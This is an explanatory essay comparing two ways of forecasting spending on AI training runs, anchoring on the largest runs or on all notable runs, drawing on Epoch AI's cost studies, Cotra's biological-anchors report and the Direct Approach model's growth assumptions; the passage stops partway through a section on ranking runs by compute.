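# Forecasting spending on AI training: the largest runs or all significant runs as the anchor

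## What a spending forecast needs: a starting cost, a growth rate and a sample of training runs

Training an AI model means running a large body of data through specialised chips, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal values. The largest training runs have become very expensive. Forecasters of AI progress often start with the cost of today's largest run and assume that it will grow by a fixed factor each year, but they disagree about the factor. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), published by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gave two growth rates from the same dataset. Costs grew about 3x a year across all 124 systems, which dated from 2009 to 2022, but only about 1.6x a year among 25 unusually large systems released since late 2015. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies spending by almost 80,000 and the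 second by 100. Epoch AI first used the lower rate in its Direct Approach model, a forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and switched to the higher rate in October 2023.

### Compute and dollars

The size of a run is its training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵, roughly a hundred million times as many, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field.

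Developers often don't publish the total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run, so Epoch AI estimates it, usually in one of two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, typically 30–50%. The second calculates the total from the model's design. For a language model, this is about 6 × parameters (the model's internal values) × tokens (the word fragments of the training text). Epoch AI applied both methods to Llama 2-70B, which Meta documented unusually well. The first method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, based on about 1.72 million chip-hours at 312 trillion FLOP a second and 40% utilisation. The second gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

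There is much less evidence about OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI based its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on secondhand reports and classes it as "speculative", meaning the true value may be 31 times higher or lower.

A spending forecast uses dollars because a FLOP count alone does not show how much a company was willing to spend, even though FLOP track the capabilities of models more closely. Chips do more work per dollar every year, so a run of fixed size keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI wanted dollar figures for its 2023 study partly to judge which developers could afford the most advanced systems. Dollars are also needed to express limits on spending, such as the Direct Approach model's cap on a single run at somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product.

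Most cost estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leave out experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

### Three ways to price the same run

The measure that Cottier and colleagues prefer is amortised cost. It charges a run for the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, and adds electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones keep arriving. Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten), which leaves a chip with about 72% of its price after one year. The calculation has three parts:

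Value per chip at the start = purchase price per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

Hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × average share of that power drawn × data-centre overhead × electricity price

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the fraction of its value that a chip loses in a year on a straight-line approximation, calculated as 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. Energy averages 9% of the total.

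Cloud rental is simpler:

Rental cost = chip-hours × hourly rental price per chip

Estimating training costs from cloud rental prices requires little information, but the estimates are about twice as high on average, because cloud companies add a margin and most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

Acquisition cost is the full bill for the cluster:

Acquisition cost = number of chips × purchase price per chip

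The price per chip here includes its share of the servers and the network, which together roughly double the price of a bare processor.

These measures give very different costs for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate about $40 million amortised and about $800 million to acquire the hardware. Stanford HAI estimated about $78 million using rental prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a figure of more than $100 million. That would fit a total that includes experiments and salaries, because Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortised hardware cost for the whole project at $90 million before staff.

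GPT-4's amortised training cost of $40 million is a twentieth of the $800 million cost of acquiring the hardware because a training run uses up only a small share of the chips' value. A three-month run uses up about 8% of their remaining value. If the chips came out two years earlier, they have already lost about half their price, so the run costs about 4% of the purchase price, before electricity. The acquisition cost helps show who can afford to compete at all, while the amortised cost helps show whether a particular model will earn back what was spent on it. Both figures are uncertain. For models trained on graphics processors (GPUs), the 90% range on an amortised estimate runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central value, which gives GPT-4 a range of $12 million to $160 million.

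Growth rates depend much less on the choice of cost measure. For the most compute-intensive models of their time, Cottier and colleagues found that amortised costs grew 2.4x a year, while rental and acquisition costs both grew 2.5x a year. The acquisition figure is slightly puzzling. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.2x a year, and a longer run uses up more of the same cluster's value, so acquisition costs should have grown by only about 2.4 ÷ 1.2, or 2x a year. Cottier and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in which models had data available for each measure. The choice of sample therefore affected the growth rate more than the choice of cost measure did.

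### How spending turns into compute

Training compute equals the dollars used up in a run times the FLOP that each dollar buys. Over time the growth rates multiply:

Growth in compute ≈ growth in amortised spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, lists annual growth of 5x in the training compute of frontier language models, 3.5x in training costs and 1.49x in chip price-performance, which is computing speed per dollar of hardware. These figures are consistent, since multiplying cost growth by price-performance growth gives 5.2x, close to the 5x growth in compute.

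The trends fit together better than one would expect, given that the compute series begins in 2020 and the chip series in 2023, and that Epoch AI measures chips by their specified speed rather than the speed they reach in training. The 90% interval on the chip figure, 36% to 66% a year, is consistent with compute growth of 4.8x to 5.8x. Performance per dollar also grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The relation between the trends holds well over several years but can be far off in any single year.

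In its 2023 study Epoch AI had used the same relation to produce the cost data in the first place. It had few details of what developers paid, so it divided each system's estimated compute by the FLOP that a dollar would have bought at the time. For its main series it took price-performance from a general trend for GPUs, which doubled every 2.5 years, and assumed that hardware lasted two years and ran at 35% of peak speed. An error in either of those last two assumptions would shift every cost by the same factor and leave the growth rate alone, which is why Epoch AI trusted its growth rates more than its individual prices. It also follows that the quarrel over dollar growth is at bottom a quarrel over compute growth. For all systems, 0.7 OOM a year in compute minus 0.12 in price-performance gives 0.58, not far from the 0.51 that the regression on costs produced. (Epoch AI's headline 0.49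 blends this with a smaller series based on the actual chips used.)

### Units, and the date of a crossing

Writers on this subject switch between describing growth in yearly factors, percentages, orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and doubling times. If g is growth in OOM a year, the yearly factor is 10^g, the percentage is (10^g − 1) × 100, and the doubling time in months is 3.6 ÷ g.

| Trend | OOM a year | Yearly factor | Percent a year | Doubling time |
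|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar (2026 dashboard) | 0.17 | 1.49x | 49% | 21 months |
| Cost, large-scale systems (2023 study) | 0.20 | 1.6x | 58% | 18 months |
| Cost, all systems (2023 study) | 0.49 | 3.1x | 209% | 7.4 months |
| Training cost (2026 dashboard) | 0.54 | 3.5x | 250% | 6.6 months |
| Training compute (2026 dashboard) | 0.70 | 5x | 400% | 5.2 months |

Percentages are the easiest to misread: growth of 200% a year is a tripling. OOM are the most convenient for forecasting because they add up, and the date at which spending reaches some threshold takes one line:

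Crossing year = starting year + (log₁₀ of the threshold − log₁₀ of the starting cost) ÷ growth in OOM a year

Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. The most expensive run in its data was for Minerva, a mid-2022 Google model for solving mathematical problems, at $3.27 million. Costs would have to grow by 4.85 orders of magnitude to reach $233 billion. If they grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 9.9 years, until 2032. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it takes 24 years, until 2046.

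### The starting level and the growth rate can come from different samples

The 2032 forecast started from the cost of the single most expensive run but took its growth rate from all 124 systems. Similarly, the Direct Approach model starts from $61 million in 2023, a figure based on a guess at what GPT-4 cost, and since October 2023 it has taken its growth rate from all significant runs. The data behind both of the 2023 growth rates ended before GPT-4 came out.

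A forecast of spending on the largest training run has to start from the cost of the largest runs. In mid-2022, the trend line for all systems stood at only about $80,000, compared with about $1 million for large-scale systems, and nobody proposes starting at $80,000. So the dispute is about whether the past growth rate of the largest runs or that of the wider field is the better guide to future spending on the largest runs.

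The starting cost still matters, but its effect is easier to bound. At a given growth rate, an error in it moves the date at which spending crosses a threshold by the same number of years, however high the threshold is. For example, using GPT-4's acquisition cost instead of its amortised cost raises the starting point by a factor of 20, or 1.3 OOM, which brings every crossing forward by 2.7 years at the faster growth rate and 6.5 years at the slower one. An error in the growth rate moves the date by more the further away the threshold is.

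### The database behind the samples

All of these samples come from Epoch AI's database of AI models, which Epoch AI first assembled for a 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. In late November 2026, the database held 3,731 models. Of these, 1,128 met a criterion for being "notable", 1,429 had an estimate of training compute, and only 225 had an estimate of cost. "All significant runs" means the notable models that have a compute estimate.

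Under the current rules of Epoch AI, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive model to date if that is more
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

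These rules have changed since 2024, when Cottier and colleagues used a version with a citation threshold of 1,000 and no cost condition. The new cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. In Epoch AI's table of frontier training costs, that is xAI's Grok 4, at $500 million, so a model now qualifies on cost alone if its training cost at least $5 million. Cheaper models can still qualify in other ways, but the wider sample now depends partly on the largest runs.

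The labels have also changed. In the 2023 study, "large-scale" meant systems far above the average compute trend of their time. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), it means any model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that Llama 2-70B easily exceeds. *Data on AI Models* defines "frontier" models as the top 10 by compute at the time of release, but the database's own frontier field uses the top 5.

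Epoch AI's staff select the notable models by hand, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the list is not a census. The report counts 95 notable models for 2025, more than 90% of them from industry. It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Both of the main methods for estimating compute rely on these figures, so the estimates are often weakest for the runs whose costs forecasters most want to predict.

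## The case for anchoring on the largest training runs

A forecast of when AI will transform the economy concerns one system or a small handful, which will probably be among the most expensive ever trained. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, so the first developer to build such a system is likely to have spent heavily. Epoch AI took this view in its 2023 study and cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a precedent because each of its four versions set a record for training cost. If this view is right, past record-setters are the best evidence of what a company will spend on the next one, and the hundred or so cheaper systems in the data are much weaker evidence.

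Financial limits are another reason to anchor on the largest runs. A laboratory that spends $10,000 on a run can multiply its budget by ten fairly easily, but a company that spends $1 billion would need $10 billion, which few companies could find. The largest budgets therefore reach financial limits first, and spending on cheaper systems could keep growing quickly for years after growth at the frontier has slowed. A growth rate fitted to all systems would then miss the slowdown.

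Neither argument implies that the growth rate is low. The best-known early estimate from the largest runs was extremely high.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted 15 results, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero at the end of 2017. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. Compute along the line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI measured compute per model rather than the capacity of the biggest data centre because it thought compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

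Growth was fast partly because it started from a low base. Until 2014 most of these results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Chips improved, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In 2018 it believed the hardware for the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but it considered the absolute limits far away because the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

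Carey (2018), in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, replied within two months that at this pace the largest experiments would quickly become unaffordable. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) priced OpenAI's trend at Google's cloud rates. A petaFLOPS-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, cost about $450. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or some $1.65 million if the chips ran at full speed. The trend line reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million.

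From there the extrapolated cost of one run passes that of the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) in October 2022, the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and a year of the Apollo programme (about $450 billion in today's terms) in October 2024. In June 2026 it passes the GDP of the United States. Cheaper chips would delay that last date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubles every four years and to May 2027 if it doubles every two. The delay is short because compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by about 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, and even the faster improvement in chips offsets only 0.15 of that.

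Lohn and Musser also checked the trend against the supply of chips. By the end of 2025, training a single model would have required every AI chip in every data centre, running for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they counted, the trend would have reached that point only a year later.

They meant all this as proof that the trend had to break, and they suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 fell well below the trend line. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 note, found less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten. Spending in 2026 is also far below the extrapolation. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year. That amount covers all of OpenAI's computing and is still only about 0.2% of 2021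 US GDP.

Anchoring on the largest runs can give very different growth rates, depending on the years covered. Training compute grew by about 1.06 OOM a year from 2012 to 2017, but by 0.4 OOM a year in a sample of 16 large-scale systems from late 2015 to 2022. AlphaGo Zero, an extreme case in both periods, comes at the end of the earlier one and near the start of the later one, which makes the earlier trend steeper and the later one flatter.

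### The estimate of 1.6x a year

For the 2023 study that produced the lower growth rate in dollars, Epoch AI started with the large-scale systems from its 2022 paper on compute trends and added five newer ones that stood out on the chart: Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT-175B, Parti and Minerva. The resulting 25 systems were released between October 2015 and June 2022, and the fitted line rises from about $30,000 to about $1 million over that period.

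The slope of 0.2 OOM a year has a 90% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4, or 1.3x to 2.5x a year. Epoch AI rounded the slope to one digit because the sample was small. The unrounded slope was 0.24 or 0.25, which is about 1.75x a year.

Only six of the large-scale systems appear in Epoch AI's smaller series, which uses the prices of the actual Nvidia chips. The slope was again 0.2 OOM a year, with the same interval, but this is very weak confirmation. The six systems also belong to the group of 25, so the two results share most of their evidence. The projected cost for 2030 has a 90% interval from $2 million to $9 billion. In the study's summary, the fitted line rises from $200 in 2016 to $70,000 in 2022, which would be about 0.45 OOM a year and is inconsistent with a slope of 0.2. Epoch AI advised readers to disregard the six-system projection.

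Epoch AI acknowledged a more basic problem with the result from 25 systems. If the cost of the largest runs grows by 0.2 OOM a year and that of the average system by 0.5, the average must eventually overtake the largest. On the fitted lines this happens around 2026, and by the start of 2030 the average system costs $500 million and a large-scale one only $80 million, which makes no sense. Either cost growth slows among the cheaper systems as they approach the frontier, or it speeds up at the frontier. Financial limits are a reason to expect the slowdown, but the regression doesn't show which will happen.

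Epoch AI attributed the low growth rate mainly to a few very expensive early systems, especially versions of AlphaGo, which made later record-setters look less extreme. It still accepted the finding that spending on the largest runs had grown more slowly, though it thought the outliers made the future cost of such runs more uncertain. It considered the slower trend the better guide to the long-run limits on spending, largely because of arguments outside the regression about how much anyone would be willing to pay.

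### Cotra's two-year doubling

The most influential of those arguments came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI). Cotra used comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain to estimate how much compute a transformative system would need, and then asked when a developer could afford it. The answer depended partly on "willingness to spend", the most anyone would pay for a single run in a given year.

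Cotra assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, after several years of rapid growth. Spending would then double every two years, or grow 1.4x a year, and reach about $100 billion by 2040. Cotra capped it at 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Cotra expected the slowdown because, beyond about $1 billion a run, even well-funded laboratories would find it noticeably harder to raise money and justify spending more. Epoch AI similarly argued in 2022 that compute can't keep growing much faster than Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, for many years. Once training budgets grow only as fast as the economy, growth in compute has to slow too.

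Epoch AI thought the growth of 0.2 OOM a year among large-scale systems suggested that the slowdown Cotra predicted might have come early, since growth was already close to her long-run rate of 0.15 two years before the date she had given. But the spending levels it projected were far below hers. Before any adjustment, Epoch AI projected that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost about $60 million on the trend for all systems and about $10 million on the large-scale trend, compared with Cotra's $1 billion.

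It is unclear whether Cotra later revised the two-year doubling. In 2023 Epoch AI noticed that the spreadsheet behind the forecast listed 2.5 years instead of the report's 2, and thought this might be a later update. If so, it slowed the forecast growth slightly, from 1.41x a year to 1.32x. In 2022 Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward to 2040, but mainly because she had come to think that a less capable system would be enough.

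*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Cotra was "pretty close" on willingness to spend but badly wrong about the speed of algorithmic progress. The verdict on spending seems generous if it refers to her assumption of 1.4x annual growth after 2025, since Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs rising 3.5x a year. But that figure includes data from before 2025, when Cotra also expected fast growth, so it doesn't cleanly test her assumption about later years.

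### From 0.39 to 0.2

Epoch AI worked out in three steps which constant growth rate would best predict the cost of training a transformative system, assuming spending grew at that rate until it hit a limit set by the size of the economy. It did not simply adopt the large-scale rate as its forecast.

| Step | OOM a year | 90% interval | Yearly factor | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
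| Mixture of the large-scale and all-systems rates | 0.39 | 0.13 to 0.55 | 2.5x | about 8,000x |
| After a cut of 25% | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2x | 1,000x |
| After a cut of 50% instead | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.6x | 100x |

The starting figure of 0.39 was a weighted mixture of the two measured rates, so the wider sample already had considerable influence on it. Epoch AI then tested the figure against a ceiling of $200 billion, roughly 1% of US GDP. Starting from the $3.27 million Minerva run, growth of 0.39 OOM a year reaches that ceiling in about 2035. Alphabet's revenue was $257.6 billion in 2021, so a run of that size was conceivable, though no company would spend most of its revenue on one model. Epoch AI put the chance of such a run by 2035 above 10% but no higher than 50%, and concluded that its best guess for growth had to be below 0.4.

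Cotra's case for a slowdown after 2025 and Lohn and Musser's argument that spending could not plausibly approach US GDP also favoured a lower rate. Epoch AI weighed all this by intuition, cut the original rate of 0.39 by 25% and rounded the result to 0.3. It called this its "independent impression", meaning what it would believe from its own reading of the evidence. For its "all-things-considered view", it gave more weight to Cotra's judgement and halved the original rate to 0.2. Epoch AI wrote that it also based the size of this cut entirely on intuition.

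The final 0.2 equals the slope measured for the 25 large-scale systems, but Epoch AI reached it by taking a higher measurement and reducing it by judgement. The match therefore doesn't show that the two methods confirm each other.

The evidence for the cuts was also weaker than it looks. Cotra's expectation of a slowdown was part of the reason for the 25% cut, and deference to Cotra was then the reason for the deeper one. Lohn and Musser's argument rules out growth of 10x a year, which would take spending past US GDP by about 2027. It is much weaker against growth of 2.5x a year, which would take spending to only 1% of US GDP by 2035. Epoch AI itself rejected the starting cost in Lohn and Musser's extrapolation. It was 70% confident that the most expensive run of 2021 had cost less than $45 million, a tenth of their figure. Lohn and Musser explained by email that they had meant the figure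 to show that the growth was unsustainable, not as an accurate estimate.

The forecast is also less conservative than its growth rate of 0.2 OOM a year makes it look, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI raised its starting cost, to $380 million for the largest run at the beginning of 2025, because it thought its method underestimated what developers paid. Second, it intended the 0.2 as an average over the whole period until transformative AI. It thought growth would most likely exceed 0.3 OOM a year for some stretch of two to five years, once AI was having an obvious effect on the economy, such as automating 1% of all jobs. A few years of rapid growth would therefore not refute the forecast.

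### The first default in the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI built the Direct Approach model later in 2023. By default, the model at first assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year (an 80% confidence interval), a range Epoch AI later described as based on the trend for "the very largest training runs". The model's technical appendix still contains the underlying normal distribution, which has a mean of 62.7% a year and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. Each simulation draws one growth rate from this distribution and applies it every year. Over ten years, spending grows about 19-fold at the low end of the range, 130-fold at the mean and 650-fold at the high end.

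This range is much narrower than the historical one. The same page gives past growth in large-scale runs as 25.9% to 151.3% a year, which is the regression's interval of 0.1 to 0.4 OOM expressed in percentages. The first default has roughly the same spread as the judgemental forecast of 0.1 to 0.3 OOM, which Epoch AI had already lowered to allow for financial limits. That forecast comes to about 32% to 90% a year when converted from a 90% to an 80% interval, assuming a normal distribution.

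The model also handles those limits separately, with a cap on the share of world output that one run can absorb:

Spending = cap × (1 − e^(−trend spending ÷ cap))

Trend spending here means the spending that the growth rate alone would produce. When it is a tenth of the cap, the formula reduces it by only 5%, and when it equals the cap, actual spending is 63% of the cap. A forecaster who lowers the growth rate because money will run out, and then also applies a cap, risks counting the same limit twice. The best defence of doing both is Cotra's point that raising money gets harder at around $1 billion a run. In most simulations the cap is many times higher than that, so the formula would barely reduce spending at that level, and only a lower growth rate could reflect the difficulty.

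## The case for anchoring on all significant runs

The higher growth rate comes from a much larger sample, the 124 notable systems in Epoch AI's 2023 study. On the fitted line, the cost of a typical system rose from about two cents in 2009 to about $80,000 in 2022.

### Two ways to price the runs

Epoch AI's two cost series differ only in the price-performance they assume. The main series uses the general trend for GPUs at each system's publication date. In that series, costs grow by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.57. The method is a little unrealistic, because developers buy chips months or years before they publish, and chips improve in jumps when new ones go on sale.

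The smaller series uses the speed and price of the chip that trained each system. GPT-3, for example, ran on Nvidia's V100, which cost about $9,000 and has a listed peak speed of 112 trillion FLOP a second. The study assumes throughout that chips run at 35% of peak speed for two years. At that rate, the V100 performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $1.1 million, compared with $700,000 under the general trend.

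Epoch AI could price only 48 systems this way. It found the training hardware for 78 of the 124, but at least 25 of those ran on Google's own chips, for which it had no prices. Costs in the smaller series grew by 0.44 OOM a year, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.52. They were also about twice as high on average as the estimates based on the general price trend, probably because Nvidia charges a premium for data-centre chips. The slower growth came from the choice of systems rather than the premium, since applying the general price trend to the same 48 systems also gave 0.44.

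Epoch AI's headline figure, a weighted mixture of the two results, is 0.49 OOM a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. That is about 3.1x a year, with a range of 2.3x to 3.6x.

The intervals for the two series come from a bootstrap, which measures how much a result depends on which data points happen to be in the sample. Epoch AI drew 1,000 random samples from its own data, with some systems appearing several times and others not at all, and fitted a line to each. The estimate is the average slope, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the slopes. In every sample, Epoch AI also multiplied each system's compute by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 to allow for errors in the compute estimates. This moved the ends of the interval by at most 0.01, because independent errors largely cancel out across so many systems. A bootstrap doesn't account for bias in how systems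 got into the database, or show that the trend will continue.

### Does the rate depend on the years chosen?

Epoch AI repeated the regressions on shorter periods:

| Period | General GPU price trend, OOM a year (90% interval) | Systems | Actual Nvidia chips, OOM a year (90% interval) | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2022 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 124 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 48 |
| 2009–August 2015 | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.75) | 23 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 9 |
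| September 2015–2022 | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.61) | 101 | 0.35 (0.14 to 0.55) | 39 |
| 20 October 2017–2022 | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.80) | 83 | – | – |

With the general price trend, growth stays between 0.44 and 0.58 orders of magnitude a year, which Epoch AI considered reasonably robust. The smaller series is much less stable, but its most extreme result comes from only nine systems.

The period from September 2015 is the most useful for comparing the two anchors because it covers the same years as the large-scale systems. Spending grew by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year in the wider sample and by 0.2 among the large-scale systems, so the gap isn't just a result of comparing different periods. The gap is still uncertain, though, because the intervals for the two estimates overlap between 0.27 and 0.4.

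A "reasonably robust" growth estimate can also produce very different forecasts. Growth of 0.44 OOM a year multiplies spending by about 25,000 over ten years, and growth of 0.58 multiplies it by about 600,000. The only difference between the two estimates is whether the regression includes 18 systems from 2015 to 2017, among them the expensive versions of AlphaGo.

Much of the precision comes from the early years. Dropping the 23 systems from before September 2015 almost triples the width of the interval, from 0.12 to 0.34 OOM, partly because costs varied more in later years. But on the fitted line, a typical system still cost only about $30 in August 2015. Growth at that level is very weak evidence of whether a company that has spent $1 billion on a run will go on to spend $3 billion.

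### The switch of 20 October 2023

By October 2023, Epoch AI had come to think that anchoring on all significant runs, instead of the very largest, was "a more sound approach", according to the Direct Approach model's update log. It changed the model's default for spending growth from 34% to 91% a year to a new range of 146% to 246% a year (an 80% interval), or about 2.5x to 3.5x.

Over ten years and before any cap, spending grows by a factor of about 8,000 to 250,000 under the new range and by at most 650 under the old one, so the two ranges don't overlap.

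The new range almost exactly matches the study's interval of 0.37 to 0.56 OOM after that interval is converted from 90% to 80%, assuming a normal distribution. So the new default, unlike the old one, is the historical trend with no reduction for financial limits. Applying the milder of the study's two cuts, 25%, would have given about 0.37 OOM, or 2.3x a year. Leaving the rate uncut avoids counting those limits twice, but it means that only the model's cap on spending now accounts for them.

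The switch changed one of the model's most important inputs. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar had compared the earlier defaults with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Those forecasts implied that spending on the largest run would grow by only about 6% to 20% a year. When Hadshar put the tournament's figures into the model, spending growth was the biggest cause of the difference in its results. Epoch AI also revised its estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance, on the day of the switch. Comparing forecasts from before and after that day therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the new anchor.

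### Reasons Epoch AI may have had

Epoch AI published no argument for the switch beyond that one sentence. Its earlier work suggests some reasons, though it's a guess that these motivated the switch.

The most obvious argument for anchoring on all significant runs is that they provide more data. Growth over ten years differs by a factor of about 80 between the two ends of the interval for the wider sample, compared with 1,000 for the 25 large-scale systems. The narrower range is more useful to a forecaster, but it describes growth in the cost of a typical notable system, not the largest ones, because the regression counts every system once, whatever its size. Epoch AI's current table, for example, lists PeptideBERT among the notable models of 2023. This biology model took about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 400 million times less than GPT-4.

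A larger sample also gives less weight to any single model, and this argument has become stronger since 2023. The cost study put AlphaGo Zero 3.7 orders of magnitude above the trend line, at an estimated $1.5 million, which implies about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's current table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 500 times less. Most of AlphaGo Zero's computing went into simulated games that generated its training data, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as training. A revision that large affects a line fitted to 25 points much more than one fitted to 124.

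The slowdown among the largest systems might also not have been real. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found slower growth in compute among 16 large-scale models but warned that it "might be the result of noise". They had picked those models by intuition and only afterwards found a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. When they looked only at models that set a record for compute, growth was as fast after September 2015 as before. The trend for the remaining models hardly changed. Still, they thought the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention.

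The wider sample also has a selection problem. Cottier and colleagues point out that some ways of identifying frontier models depend on which non-frontier models happen to be in the database. They were criticising definitions based on distance from the average trend, but the criticism applies more strongly to a growth rate fitted to all the models. In the 2022 data, models from 2020 onwards were often too new to judge by citations, so the researchers relied more on their own judgement. If that led them to favour large models in the later years, the measured growth would be too high.

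### Are smaller projects just catching up?

The main objection is that the average cost of a notable run can grow faster than the cost of the largest runs. While the rest of the field is catching up with the frontier, its spending growth reflects how far behind it started, and should slow once the gap has closed.

Language models fit this description well. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models had grown 9.5x a year (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x) since June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown only 4.1x a year since 2010. For the ten largest language models at each point in time, growth slowed to about 5x a year around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, when language models reached the frontier of AI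 as a whole.

Growth in training compute slowed across OpenAI's own models. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, released two years earlier. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3 and took about 70 times as much compute, an increase of 4.5x a year.

A forecaster who relied on all notable language models would have missed this, because the regression on the full group showed no clear slowdown. Its rate of 9.5x a year would overestimate growth at the top by a factor of about 13 over four years if the true rate was 5x. But the break could have come anytime from April 2019 to December 2021, and Epoch AI thought growth of up to 7x a year since then was also consistent with the evidence. These rates are for compute. Spending would grow more slowly for both groups because chips get cheaper, but the ratio between the two groups' rates should stay about the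 same.

Spending on typical runs can't grow faster than spending on the largest runs indefinitely, because typical runs can't overtake the largest ones. Over a long enough period, the two growth rates should therefore be similar, and the full set of significant runs provides more data for estimating long-run growth.

The longer records mostly support this. Epoch AI's latest regression covers 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025 and finds that compute grew 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x. But the field as a whole does not normally catch up with the largest runs. Epoch AI found that between 2010 and June 2020, compute grew 3.2x a year among all notable models and 6.9x among those in the top ten at release. The largest runs were pulling away, so a forecast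 based on the wider sample would have been too low.

So the wider sample can mislead in either direction for as long as a decade. More data doesn't fully solve this, because the extra precision depends on a long history. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated compute growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, which is too wide to show whether typical runs were then growing faster or slower than the largest ones.

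## The case for ranking runs by compute and following the top few

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers went back to the largest runs but changed the rule for choosing them. They counted a model as part of the frontier if fewer than ten models had used more compute by the day it came out. Previously, they had chosen models based on how far each stood above the average compute trend of its time.

### Ranking each model on its release date

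The procedure compares each model with every model released before it. A model that ranks in the top N by compute enters the sample and stays there, even after larger models overtake it. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute or cost over time then gives the growth rate.

The cut-off for the top ten rises as larger models come out. The language model LUKE, released in October 2020, took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to train. Nine models in Epoch AI's table of frontier training costs had already used more, so LUKE just made the top ten. Three months later OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E, which used more than twice as much compute as LUKE, and after that a new model of LUKE's size would have missed the list.

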